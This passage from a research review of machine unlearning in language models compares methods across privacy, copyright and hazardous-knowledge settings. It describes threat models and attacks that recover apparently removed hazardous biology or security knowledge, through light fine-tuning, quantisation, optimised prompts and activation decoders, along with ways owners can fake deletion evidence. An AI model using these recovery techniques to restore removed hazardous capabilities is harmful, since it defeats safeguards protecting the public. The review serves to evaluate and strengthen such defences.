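| Harry Potter | Mistral | 31.6 / unclear | 32.6 / 31.2 | 22.9 / 7.8 |
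| Harry Potter | Llama 3 | 31.5 / 8.7 | 33.4 / 29.4 | 16.3 / 5.0 |

With textbook-style text, the methods rank in nearly the same order for dangerous subjects as for a children's story. ELM came last in all six rows, and rerouting came first in five. This is the best evidence in these papers that a method's quality can carry over between purposes.

This result covers only part of what compliance requires. Like WMDP, the Harry Potter test measures knowledge removal, using four-option questions about a subject the model learned in pretraining. Nobody checked whether the model could still recite the novels, which is probably what a publisher would care about most. The textbook-style text didn't come from the novels either, so under the data-removal definition it doesn't identify the data to remove, and the result provides no evidence about deletion requests.

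The kind of text mattered more than the subject. When Zhu and colleagues used excerpts from the novels, RMU cut Llama 3's score on the mathematics problems from 75% to 21%. With textbook-style text about the same books, the model kept 73%. Rerouting worked well with either. On computer security, rerouting was the one that failed, dropping Mistral's mathematics score from 50% to 4% with WMDP's documents but not with textbook-style text. (For RMU with the novels on Mistral, Zhu and colleagues give an overall score of 13.6, but the separate scores imply about 30.)

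### A search for a separate loss for each task

Batorski and Swoboda use a program to search for the best loss on each benchmark. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open-weight model, writes candidate losses as short pieces of code. Each loss may use only the average log-probabilities of the forget and retain texts under the current and original models. The program fine-tunes a model with each candidate, scores it with equal weight on forgetting and ability, and returns the best candidates and their results to Qwen for revision. The search tries 10 initial candidates, then 25 revisions, then 30 more, for a total of 65, which takes 10 to 20 hours on two processors.

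The losses Batorski and Swoboda found had mixed results against the published ones. On WMDP, the winning loss cut biology accuracy to 25% and kept MMLU at 53%, compared with 44% for SimNPO. On MUSE's news articles, the winning loss had a leakage score of 4 against SimNPO's 73, but it left more of the facts (51 against 45) and more copied wording (19 against 2, though a retrained model scores 21). When the task was to forget 10% of the authors in TOFU, gradient difference kept slightly more ability than the winning loss (59 against 58) but forgot much less. Batorski and Swoboda conclude that the best losses differ substantially between benchmarks and that researchers should fit the loss to the data.

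One of their experiments bears on whether the losses differ by *purpose*. They took the loss found on TOFU and used it unchanged on other benchmarks. It worked fairly well on WMDP, lowering accuracy from 73% to 33% while MMLU fell only from 65% to 62%. It failed on MUSE's news articles, where the model scored 64 on facts from the forgotten articles, against 63 before unlearning, and the leakage score stayed near its worst possible value. It also did much worse on MUSE's books than the loss found for them.

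A loss chosen for personal data on TOFU also worked for hazardous biology on WMDP, but not for copyrighted text on MUSE. If transfer depended on the purpose of unlearning, the loss should have failed on WMDP instead, since TOFU and MUSE both come from compliance work. Batorski and Swoboda attribute the failure to the long passages and the leakage test in MUSE. They transferred only this one loss, so the experiment doesn't show whether a loss found on WMDP would work on TOFU.

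The search chose losses using the same kinds of forgetting and ability scores that it reports, which favours it over methods that had fewer tries. It was not allowed to use activations, so it could not have found a method like RMU. It also rewards forgetting without limit. Its model, after unlearning 5% of TOFU's authors, gave answers that had no overlap with the correct ones, while a retrained model's answers overlapped by 39%. That would suit someone who wants to remove the topic, but it overshoots the standard for a deletion request.

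Another test suggests that TOFU does not separate methods well. Batorski and Swoboda sampled up to 50 loss functions from Qwen without revising them, and the best one matched the published methods on the 5% test. Some of the sampled losses were nonsense that trained the model to give the forbidden answers *more* often.

### What could change the order

The settings differ a great deal in how much the material to be removed overlaps with the material to be kept. For MUSE's books, the retain set consists of fan-written wiki pages about Harry Potter, so the method has to separate the novels from other writing about the same characters. WMDP's usual retain set is general Wikipedia text, which is easy to separate from virology but leaves neighbouring subjects unprotected. When Zhu and colleagues used rerouting with textbook-style text to remove computer security knowledge from Mistral, overall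 MMLU accuracy fell only from 60% to 57%, but accuracy on its computer security section fell from 66% to 34%. An average over many subjects can hide this damage, and a method that looks precise on WMDP may remove too much when a request concerns one patient among thousands of similar ones.

Length affects NPO more than the other methods. Fan and colleagues split TOFU's forget set into its shorter and longer answers, and NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer half. NPO uses the probability of the whole answer, so small drops per token add up to a large drop for a long answer. SimNPO prevents this by averaging over tokens. Researchers usually cut long documents into pieces of a fixed maximum size (Zhu and colleagues used 512 tokens for RMU), so the pieces in a forget set of scientific papers may vary too little in length for averaging to help much. This could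 be one reason SimNPO's lead disappeared in Batorski and Swoboda's WMDP results, though nobody has tested it.

A forget set may also include material the model never learned. Fan and colleagues trained a model on only half of TOFU's 5% forget set, then used NPO and SimNPO to unlearn the whole set. NPO's forget quality was 0.47 on the unseen half and zero on the half the model had memorised. SimNPO scored 0.70 on both halves. In hazardous biology, developers often don't know which papers in the forget set were in the training data, so uneven memorisation is probably common.

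The order of methods may also depend on whether the model learned the material in pretraining or in fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues' Harry Potter questions concern a copyrighted subject. The models learned both this subject and WMDP's in pretraining, and the methods ranked in the same order on both. This fits the idea that when the model learned the material matters more than why it is being removed, but all three methods came from safety work, and none is a standard choice for deletion requests.

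### The comparison that is missing

In each of these papers, when the purpose of the removal changes, so does the model, the texts, the origin of the knowledge or the test. Shkabrii and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison. They compared methods at every level of forgetting in eight settings, including personal information, hazardous knowledge, and copyrighted books and news, and their own method, PINT, did best on average. But each benchmark still has its own forget set and source of knowledge, so if the methods ranked differently between settings, there would be several possible explanations.

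A controlled comparison would use one small model and two targets: records of invented people and texts on an invented technical subject. Researchers would add each target once during pretraining and once by fine-tuning, giving four conditions, and would match the texts' lengths and their overlap with the retain set. Someone who had invented none of the methods would tune them all with the same number of trials. Four methods would be too few, because two unrelated rankings of four would be identical by chance one time in 24. Testing eight methods, with 27 trials per method in each condition, would take 864 runs, or about 720 GPU-hours at the rate of Shkabrii and colleagues' experiments, plus the pretraining.

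If the ranking of methods depended on whether a model learned the facts in pretraining or fine-tuning, but not on whether they concerned people or a technical subject, the trouble with TOFU would be that models learn its facts too late in training. A deletion benchmark built on pretraining data would then also help safety researchers choose a method. If the ranking differed between people and technical subjects with everything else matched, developers would need separate methods for legal deletion and for safety, and a high rank on one would be no reason to use a method for the other.

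## What each setting assumes about an opponent

Researchers produced most of the scores in the previous section by asking a model fixed questions and recording its answers. Whether such a score is good enough depends on who else will use the model, what access they have, and how hard they will work to recover the removed material. Security researchers call a description of these things a threat model.

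In compliance work, the company that holds the model also removes the data, and researchers usually assume that it wants to comply. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, write that "we have no adversaries in our setting" and ask how an honest company can tell whether its deletion procedures work. Even an honest company may leave some trace of a record, which membership inference tries to detect.

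Safety work assumes that someone will try to recover the removed knowledge. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes two attackers. One can only send prompts to a company's service and read the replies. The other downloads the unlearned model and fine-tunes it on a small part of the forget set. An attacker using a fine-tuning service has a level of access between these two, since they can supply training examples and use the resulting model but never hold its parameters. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that most published tests assume an attacker who can only send prompts, which understates the threat in most real deployments.

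The table compares typical assumptions. Its last column is a rough judgement, not a legal threshold.

| Setting | Opponent | Access | What counts as failure | Tolerable leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Often none; otherwise someone curious about a particular person | Prompts, sometimes to the model before and after deletion | A test detects the person's record, or the model reveals her details | Almost none for any one person |
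| Copyright | A rights holder collecting evidence, who already has the text | Prompts, and possibly more if a court orders it | The model reproduces protected passages | Facts and short phrases, but not long copied passages |
| Hazardous knowledge behind an interface | A user who wants help causing harm | Prompts, and perhaps a fine-tuning service, both of which the company can monitor | The model gives help that the user could not easily get elsewhere | Many scattered facts, but no working procedure |
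| Hazardous knowledge in open weights | The same user, or a more skilled person who shares a restored model | The parameters, with no monitoring or time limit | Someone restores the knowledge for less effort than learning it another way | The same, counting everything an attacker could restore |

### Why the tolerable amount differs

Suppose a company removes 10,000 people's addresses from a model and the removal works for 99% of them. The model can still reveal where the other 100 people live, and each of them has a complaint even though the removal worked for everyone else.

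Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* that nobody can work out one person's social insurance number from another's, or from a date of birth. Knowledge of cyberattacks can't be isolated in this way because, as Barez and colleagues pointed out, dangerous abilities can be rebuilt from harmless knowledge.

A single correct fact about a pathogen, such as which animals carry it, is often in a textbook and gives an attacker little. A procedure is different because its steps have to work together. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps and a model gets each one right independently. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it gets the whole procedure right about 36% of the time. At 70%, it does so less than once in a thousand attempts. A model could therefore answer most questions about the subject correctly and still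 be of little use to someone who needs the whole procedure.

Real attackers would do better than this calculation suggests, because they can look up the easy steps and learn from failed experiments. A developer therefore has most reason to remove the steps that are hard to find elsewhere, and an average score on multiple-choice questions doesn't show whether those steps are gone. The possible harm is also much larger than that from exposing one person's address, so a developer might reasonably accept thousands of leaked facts but not one complete procedure.

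### Definitions of deletion that include other people

Garg and colleagues define deletion by comparing two worlds. In the real one, a woman gives a company her data and later asks it to delete them. In the ideal one, she never contacts the company. The company is "deletion-compliant" if its stored state, together with everything outsiders have seen, has almost the same distribution in both worlds. They assume the company is honest, but the outsiders can include an attacker who tells the woman what to submit and when to ask for its deletion.

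Because outsiders must see the same things in both worlds, the company can never show her data to anyone, even before she asks for deletion. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, object that this rules out a public bulletin board, where people post messages for others to read. They call Garg and colleagues' definition "deletion-as-confidentiality" and propose "deletion-as-control" instead. Under this definition, the company may use a person's data freely until she asks for deletion. Afterwards, its state may depend on her data only through effects the data have already had on other people. If Bob copied Alice's post into his own post, the company can delete hers and keep his.

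Under deletion-as-control, the company is compared with an imaginary copy that receives everyone else's messages but never dealt with Alice. The real company's state must be one that this copy could plausibly have reached. A company that trains a model with differential privacy and then deletes the dataset can ignore later deletion requests and still meet this condition. If every contributor asked for deletion, a definition based on retraining would leave the company with a useless model, but deletion-as-control would let it keep the one it had.

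In *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, Godin and Lamontagne (2022) relax Garg and colleagues' definition differently. They require, roughly, that the company keep nothing about the person that others don't already know. Cohen and colleagues reply that this would let a bulletin board keep a deleted post forever once somebody had read it.

Deletion-as-control suits a person who wants a company to stop using her data. It is the wrong goal for hazardous knowledge, because it can be met even if an attacker learns everything before the deletion and publishes it afterwards.

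### When one person's deletion exposes another

Even perfect retraining can harm people who never asked for deletion. Suppose a company has five salaries, of 30, 35, 40, 50 and 60 thousand, and publishes the median, 40 thousand. The person earning 60 thousand asks for deletion, and the company recalculates the median from the remaining four, taking the lower of the two middle values. It now publishes 35 thousand, the exact salary of someone who did not ask for deletion.

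Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) give this example, without the salaries, in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*. They concede that an exact median reveals someone's data even before any deletion, so they also construct a task that a company can perform once with differential privacy. An attacker who controls a few of the records can still reconstruct almost the whole dataset by having those records deleted one by one and tracking how the answers change. The researchers designed the task for the proof, so it doesn't show that a language model would leak its training data this way.

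Cohen and colleagues call an algorithm "undeleted-safe" if an attacker could have predicted its later outputs from its first output and the deleted values alone. A published total passes, because anyone who knows the deleted number can subtract it. The exact median fails. Deletion-as-control does not prevent the problem, because perfect retraining satisfies it. (Aloni Cohen co-wrote both papers.)

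*Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) describes a version of this threat for machine-learning services. A user asks for deletion, queries the model before and after, and uses the differences to infer whether other people's records are still in the training data. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) assumes instead that compliance requires the company to take the old model offline at once, so an attacker sees only the new one. This is reasonable for a hosted service, although a user could save the old model's answers in advance. The assumption doesn't hold for an open-weight model.

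### Requests designed to do damage

Researchers often test unlearning on randomly chosen records, but real requesters have reasons for asking. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, distinguish requesters who can react to earlier deletions from those who can't, and requesters who coordinate from those who act alone. In one example, a company invites deletion requests before it releases a model's parameters. Bob checks the model, finds that it does not repeat his personal details, and makes no request. After the company processes other people's requests, the final model does repeat his details, but it is too late for him to ask. In another example, a guild of romance novelists votes to have all its members' books removed together.

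To find the worst case, Cianfarani and Cohen consider requesters who want to make the model as inaccurate as possible. They estimate how much each training example contributes to the model's accuracy, using the Shapley value from game theory, and request deletion of the most valuable ones. This damaged image classifiers clearly more than random requests did. They also cite Gupta and colleagues' finding that SISA's guarantee fails against people who choose their requests after seeing the updated models.

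An attacker can also target one subject. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) considers an attacker who wants a model to lose its knowledge of people or things whose removal he isn't allowed to request. He instead requests the removal of permitted targets whose representations in the model overlap with theirs. He can find the overlaps directly if he has the model's parameters, or estimate them from a similar model if he doesn't.

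*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes another method, which starts before training. A contributor submits poisoned examples along with others that cancel their effect, so that the company notices nothing. He then asks the company to delete the cancelling examples, and the deletion activates the attack.

Companies can check that the data in a request were in the training set, but that would not catch this contributor. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes that people name only what they want removed and that the company find the relevant material. This stops people from supplying a malicious forget set, but the company must then decide which facts are about the person. Safety teams mostly avoid these problems because they choose their own forget sets.

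### Owners who only claim to have deleted

Garg and colleagues observe that companies usually gain nothing by honouring deletion requests. They add that a company cannot in general prove it has deleted someone's data, because it could always keep a secret copy.

A dishonest company can also fake the usual signs of unlearning. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that the company supplies the outputs the auditor examines, and demonstrates two tricks on classifiers. One changes only the final layer. The other leaves the model's knowledge in place but returns the probabilities the model would give to an unseen record of the same class. Both can pass several output-based tests.

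Cryptography offers only a partial answer. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it carried out a calculation without revealing the data or the model. *ZK-APEX* (2025) warns that such a proof can look valid even when the company has forged its training record using the method Alkhatib and colleagues describe, in which it trains on retained examples that change the parameters in nearly the same way as the deleted ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) say in *zkUnlearner* that they have the first effective defences against the best known forgeries. Even an unforgeable proof would cover only the calculation, and the company could still have a copy of the old model.

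### Litigants who probe for copied text

Copyright owners can be opponents in court. Xu and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the alleged unauthorised use of their articles. A newspaper already has all the articles it is looking for, whereas safety tests usually give the attacker only part of the forget set. The newspaper can paste in the opening of each article, try several prompts, and keep the closest matches. If it tries 50,000 articles and the model copies 0.1% of them, it has 50 examples to show a court, so a low average rate of copying wouldn't protect the developer.

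A newspaper that gets a model to reproduce its articles already has the text, so the result matters as evidence of how the company used the articles or of what other users could obtain. The company might reply that ordinary users don't prompt a model this way. Copyright benchmarks should therefore report the worst passages as well as the average, and how much of the original the tester had to supply.

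### Auditing a claim of deletion

The auditor's access limits what an audit can show. *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of auditor: an ordinary user who sees only the released model, an owner or regulator who has the versions from before and after deletion, and an auditor who can also inspect the parameters.

Gulati and Wunder begin by checking a common audit, which compares deleted records with records the model never saw and counts an AUC near 0.5 (no better than guessing) as success. They ran it on models retrained without the deleted records, which should pass. On a set of book excerpts, one such model scored 0.257. The deleted excerpts had probably been in the model's pretraining data and the comparison excerpts had probably not, so the audit was detecting a difference left over from pretraining. When the comparison excerpts came from the same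 source as the deleted ones, the score was 0.523.

Where the audit worked, they required a method to meet several conditions at once. The AUC had to be between 0.45 and 0.55. The model's error on the deleted records had to rise at least half as much as retraining would raise it, while its error on retained records could change by at most a fifth of that amount. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, could rise by at most 10% on retained and on unseen text. None of the versions of gradient difference, NPO or SCRUB they tried met all the conditions. They tested models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and only data added by fine-tuning, so the thresholds may not suit other cases.

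Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, audit a method instead of a single deletion. They train a model many times, each time including a random half of certain batches of data and then unlearning them. An auditor then guesses from each unlearned model which batches it once contained. If the method works, the guesses should be right about half the time. The success rate gives a lower limit on ε, which bounds how much the probability of any outcome can differ between unlearned and retrained models. Two methods with mathematical guarantees gave very small limits. Several without guarantees often gave limits above 50, which would allow the probabilities to differ by a factor of more than 10²¹. A small limit doesn't prove that a method works, since a better auditor might guess more accurately.

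Both audits need repeated training runs, so they need the company's cooperation. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026), which tests deletion from financial models, considers repeated training realistic for an owner or an appointed auditor, who can keep the code and data fixed and retrain with several random seeds. An individual customer cannot do this.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that the company produce the evidence. It would measure how much less probable each text is under the new model than under the old one, and show that the fall is larger for the deleted data than for the rest. None of 11 existing methods met this condition while also forgetting well, preserving ability and resisting membership inference. Their own system does better on average, but it leaves the customer's data in the model, because the original model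 drafts every answer and a filter rejects drafts that reveal forgotten material. The company would also have a motive to fake the evidence.

### Which assumptions carry over

A dishonest model owner matters as much for safety as for privacy. A developer that says it has removed knowledge of pathogens from a model may want permission to release the model, and a regulator should not rely on the developer's own scores alone. But for material learned in pretraining, an auditor rarely has a model retrained without it for comparison, so the auditor would have to try to recover the knowledge instead.

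Fine-tuning attacks matter to privacy wherever people can get a model's parameters or use a fine-tuning service. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) tests a privacy defence against an attacker who knows the private details of four of five protected people, fine-tunes the model until it recites them, and then asks about the fifth. The defence held, though five people is a very small test. Such tests are easier to interpret for privacy than for pathogens. A model can't deduce a random identity number, so if fine-tuning on other people's details brings back the right one, the number was still in the model. But a model that recovers a fact about a virus may have worked it out from related knowledge.

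Hu and colleagues give a reason to use tougher tests on private data. Their auditor, who had the model's parameters and knew the unlearning method, recovered up to 97% of the postcodes that one model seemed to have forgotten. This is evidence of one weakness in some methods, but it doesn't show that every deletion request needs the same scrutiny. A company that offers only a chat service and holds people's shopping preferences probably doesn't need to assume an attacker with a week of computing time. The case for tougher tests is stronger if the company releases the parameters, finds repeated attempts in its logs to extract details about named individuals, or holds the addresses of people in hiding.

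In less obvious cases, an experiment could show whether a company needs to test deletions against active attackers. The company would add 1,000 invented people with random nine-digit numbers to its fine-tuning data, unlearn 500 of them, and check that the model passes its ordinary deletion test. It would also train a copy without those 500. Testers would then try to recover the deleted numbers from both models, with the same budget for each and the access a real opponent would have. If they succeeded with the unlearned model but not with the copy, the ordinary test would have missed something a real opponent could exploit, and the company would need to test against active attackers. If they recovered none from either, the ordinary test would probably be enough for that kind of data and level of access.

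## What tests of knowledge recovery have found

Between June and October 2024, four groups of researchers reported that they could recover much of the knowledge that unlearning had apparently removed from language models. They did this by training the models a little further, sometimes on harmless text, or by storing the parameters at lower precision. By 2026, a few unlearning methods had withstood some of the same tests.

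### A little harmless training

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could recover a forgotten fact after fine-tuning on text that doesn't contain it. The attacker can fine-tune the unlearned model but has neither the original model nor the full forget set. In one experiment, gradient ascent was used to make Phi-1.5, a small language model, forget ten of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. The original model had named *Le Petit Sultan* as one of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's famous books, and the unlearned model named "Tensor Law" instead. After fine-tuning on questions about another of his books, the model named *Le Petit Sultan* again. This kind of recovery worked more than 70% of the time after light unlearning and less often after heavier unlearning.

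They also used Eldan and Russinovich's method to make a Llama 2 model forget Harry Potter, then trained it on passages that never mention Hermione Granger. Before this training, the unlearned model called the character who campaigns for house-elves "Emily". Afterwards, it called her Hermione Granger. A model retrained without the novels would probably know her name too, so the result is evidence only that the method fails to remove knowledge of the subject.

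Hu and colleagues took two models that had been trained to unlearn hazardous knowledge and trained them further on general text based on public articles. In one example about influenza, GPT-4 scored the relevance of a model's answer at 8 before unlearning, 1 afterwards and 8 again after the extra training. These scores don't measure accuracy, and a model can write fluently about a subject and still be wrong.

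Researchers disagree about why training on harmless text can bring back unlearned knowledge. Hu and colleagues point to correlations in the data. In a simplified setting, they found that the more strongly two keywords were correlated, the more easily relearning one brought back the other. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that shared topic plays only a limited role and attributes the effect to similar sentence structure. On that account, a forget set full of similarly built sentences teaches the model to avoid a form of answer, and training on other text in the same form can reverse this. Varying the sentence structure in the forget set suppressed relearning and sped up forgetting.

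Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, studied only hazardous knowledge. They used Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, and assumed full access to its parameters. They compared RMU and NPO with DPO, which they used to train the model to refuse questions about hazardous subjects. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions and on MMLU.

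| State of the model | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, before any protection | 64.4% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Biology, after unlearning or refusal training | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Biology, after fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Biology, with an optimised text prefix and no change to the model | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Biology, after disabling 0.9% to 2.4% of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
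| MMLU after protection (58.1% before) | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples reversed most of RMU's unlearning and lowered the model's MMLU score by less than two points. Łucki and colleagues somewhat overstate the result when they call the examples unrelated to the hazardous material, because the examples came from the retain set, which covers general biology. Li and colleagues had already found that closely related text tended to reteach what RMU was removing. Still, ten passages can hardly contain the answers to 1,273 questions, so the model had probably kept much of the knowledge it appeared to have lost.

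RMU had a reputation for resisting automated prompt attacks, but Łucki and colleagues broke it by adapting one such attack to the way RMU works. A tool that reads a model's intermediate layers recovered fewer answers after RMU than after refusal training (31.8% against 48.2%). They still conclude that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, much as refusal training does.

### Ruling out re-teaching

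If a tester fine-tunes an unlearned model on the forgotten papers and its score rises, the model may have recovered knowledge that unlearning left in place, or it may have learned the papers again. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that separates the two possibilities in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

The test uses facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of 20th-century events. Each set has 785 facts, and the unlearning algorithm targets all of them. The tester then trains the unlearned model on 628 of the facts and asks it about the other 157. If the model can now answer correctly, the information must still have been in its weights, because the 628 facts don't reveal the others.

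The underlying definition of removal is strict. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. An algorithm has removed that fact if the unlearned weights would have come out the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the true year been 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y is zero:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Deeb and Roger applied RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers to an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, limiting the loss of accuracy on retained material to 5%. After the unlearned model and the original received the same retraining, the unlearned model's accuracy was at least 88% of the original's on historical dates, general knowledge and WMDP questions.

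That ratio somewhat overstates the recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70%, a ratio of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is still about 81% of the original's advantage over guessing. Retraining brought the dates back even when RMU was applied aggressively enough to cut accuracy on retained material to 25%.

Their fourth set consisted of randomly generated birthdays, which they taught the model by fine-tuning before unlearning. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers both worked on this set, with ratios below 35%. A model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, so retraining recovered little or nothing. RMU still failed. As a check, Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen any birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2% on the birthdays left out of the retraining.

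The test can show that knowledge is still there but can't prove that it is gone. A method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might pass, because training on some facts would not uncover the others. The test also requires independent facts, and a skill such as coding doesn't divide into independent pieces. It therefore reveals little about the dangerous abilities that worry Barez and colleagues most.

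### Forgetting that rounding undoes

Zhang, Wang and colleagues recovered knowledge without any training data in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). (A different Zhang led the work on NPO.) They compressed unlearned models by quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. The usual method divides the largest weight in a block by 2^(N−1), where N is the number of bits, to get a step size. It then rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of that step.

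Suppose the largest weight is 0.8. With four bits, the gap between representable values is 0.1. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.234 to 0.226, both values round to 0.2 and the change disappears. With eight bits, the gap is 0.00625 and the two values stay distinct. Unlearning makes many such small changes because developers want to preserve the model's other abilities. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and its peak in MUSE's unlearning runs was one-thirtieth of the peak used to train Llama 3 8B.

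Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO, with and without a retain loss, on MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter books. Models unlearned with a retain loss retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, which rose to 83% after four-bit quantisation. For gradient ascent with a KL retain loss on the books, it rose from 13% to about 89%.

Rounding a model's weights can't add knowledge, so the recovery is unusually clean evidence that the knowledge had stayed in the model. The proposed remedy is a higher learning rate, applied only to the parts of the model most closely tied to the forget set. It reduced the recovery, but the outcome depended heavily on the exact settings and the resulting models were unstable.

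### One prompt search on both benchmarks

Researchers continued to look for weaknesses in the parameters. According to Łucki and colleagues, Che and colleagues ran a series of ready-made attacks against eight techniques for removing capabilities, including RMU, and all were vulnerable to some extent. An ordinary user of a chat service can't access the parameters. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) used only prompts.

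Rybak and colleagues tested a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned 10% of TOFU's authors and an eight-billion-parameter one that had unlearned WMDP's biology. For each question about the unlearned material, a second language model rewrote the prompt in up to five rounds, guided by how much of the answer each version drew out, for 4,220 versions in all. The figures are the percentage of questions for which the model's output revealed the answer.

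| Method | TOFU, plain question | TOFU, after search | WMDP, plain question | WMDP, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2 | 60 | 22 | 33 |
| NPO | 5 | 36 | 25 | 60 |
| "I don't know", ordinary training | 0.5 | 22 | 32 | 93 |
| "I don't know", preference training | 0 | 22 | 28 | 69 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 8 | 21 | 31 |

SimNPO leaked much more than NPO on TOFU and much less on WMDP, although their ordinary forgetting scores were close on both benchmarks. Gradient difference leaked least on both, but it badly damaged the model in other groups' tests, and a damaged model has less knowledge left to leak.

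The high figures should be discounted because the search uses the right answer. On WMDP, it looks for wording that makes the model prefer the correct letter, and with thousands of attempts it might find such wording even for a model that is only guessing. The two results tables include no model that never learned the material. A TOFU model retrained without the forgotten authors would have been an easy control and would have shown how much of the 60% came from the search alone.

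### A defence that mostly held

RepNoise, an early defence designed to resist fine-tuning, failed when Deeb and Roger tested it. They tried many more training settings than usual, and fine-tuning the protected model gave scores as good as fine-tuning the unprotected one.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, had more success in May 2026, and they offer an explanation of why earlier methods failed. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along thousands of others. Ordinary unlearning mostly moves activations along the few high-variance directions, which are common to many texts. Relearning restores those first. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of a change that relearning reverses along one direction is about

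1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

where σ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the high-variance directions so that the forget loss acts only on the rest. They combined it with two techniques from Sondej and Yang. MLP Breaking is a forget loss that turns some of the model's internal outputs away from their original directions, and CIR removes common components from each training update. They used Deeb and Roger's test on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that scored 65.1% on MMLU before unlearning.

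| Target (original score) | Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (64.0%) | RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| | MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |
| Computer security (57.6%) | RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| | MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |
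| Historical dates (68.4%) | RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| | MLP Breaking + CIR | 32.7% | 39.4% | 64.6% |
| | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

The full combination left little knowledge to recover and lowered MMLU by at most 1.3 points. Much of the benefit came from CIR. On biology, the score returned to 58.8% with MLP Breaking alone, 57.5% when only MCU was added, and 29.7% when only CIR was added. MCU helps once CIR is in place, and Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern on models from two other families.

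The result may not last. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test MCU against quantisation or prompt attacks. MMLU may also miss damage to neighbouring subjects. An attacker who has the hazardous papers can still train the model on them, though O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted this kind of training for up to 10,000 steps.

### Knowledge in the hidden layers

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (September 2026) trained a small decoder on the activations of each layer of unlearned models. They used 80% of the questions the models were meant to forget, then tested whether the decoder could answer the other 20%. One question, from MUSE's news articles, asked in which year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a decoder reading its 28th layer gave the correct answer, 2005.

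Such leaks appeared on TOFU, MUSE's news articles and WMDP's biology questions, with nearly every unlearning method. RMU did worse on WMDP than one would expect from its multiple-choice score. Earlier probes had found little in RMU's layers, but those probes only chose between options, whereas this decoder writes out an answer.

The mathematical part of the paper shows how a model can contain information that its output doesn't reveal. If some pattern in the activations adds the same amount to the score of every possible next token, the model's probabilities don't change. Information can stay in that pattern without affecting what the model writes until further training lets it influence the output.

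Reisizadeh and colleagues then built a method, PARS, that trains the model against such a decoder. They tested it on TOFU and MUSE but not on WMDP. On the news articles, 75 steps of fine-tuning on part of the forget set raised the score for copied wording from 0.3 to 41.5 for NPO and from 0.9 to 26.8 for PARS. The score for knowing the facts rose from 41.3 to 50.1 for NPO and from 40.1 to 45.3 for PARS. PARS also lowered the model's score on questions about retained articles from 55.2 to 41.7, and the competing methods lowered it too. Reisizadeh and colleagues claim that PARS cut copying after relearning by 61% compared with SAM, an earlier defence against relearning, but their results table implies about 35%. On TOFU, PARS and NPO both scored 20.4 after relearning.

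This relearning test is weaker than Deeb and Roger's, because the tester trains on part of the same text that the score covers. After relearning, the SimNPO model copied more than the original model had, 78.9 against 56.3, so the training must have taught it some of the wording from scratch.

### Is recovery easier for one purpose?

The next table compares the three kinds of material. Because the scores measure different things, the last column gives the share of the lost score that was recovered.

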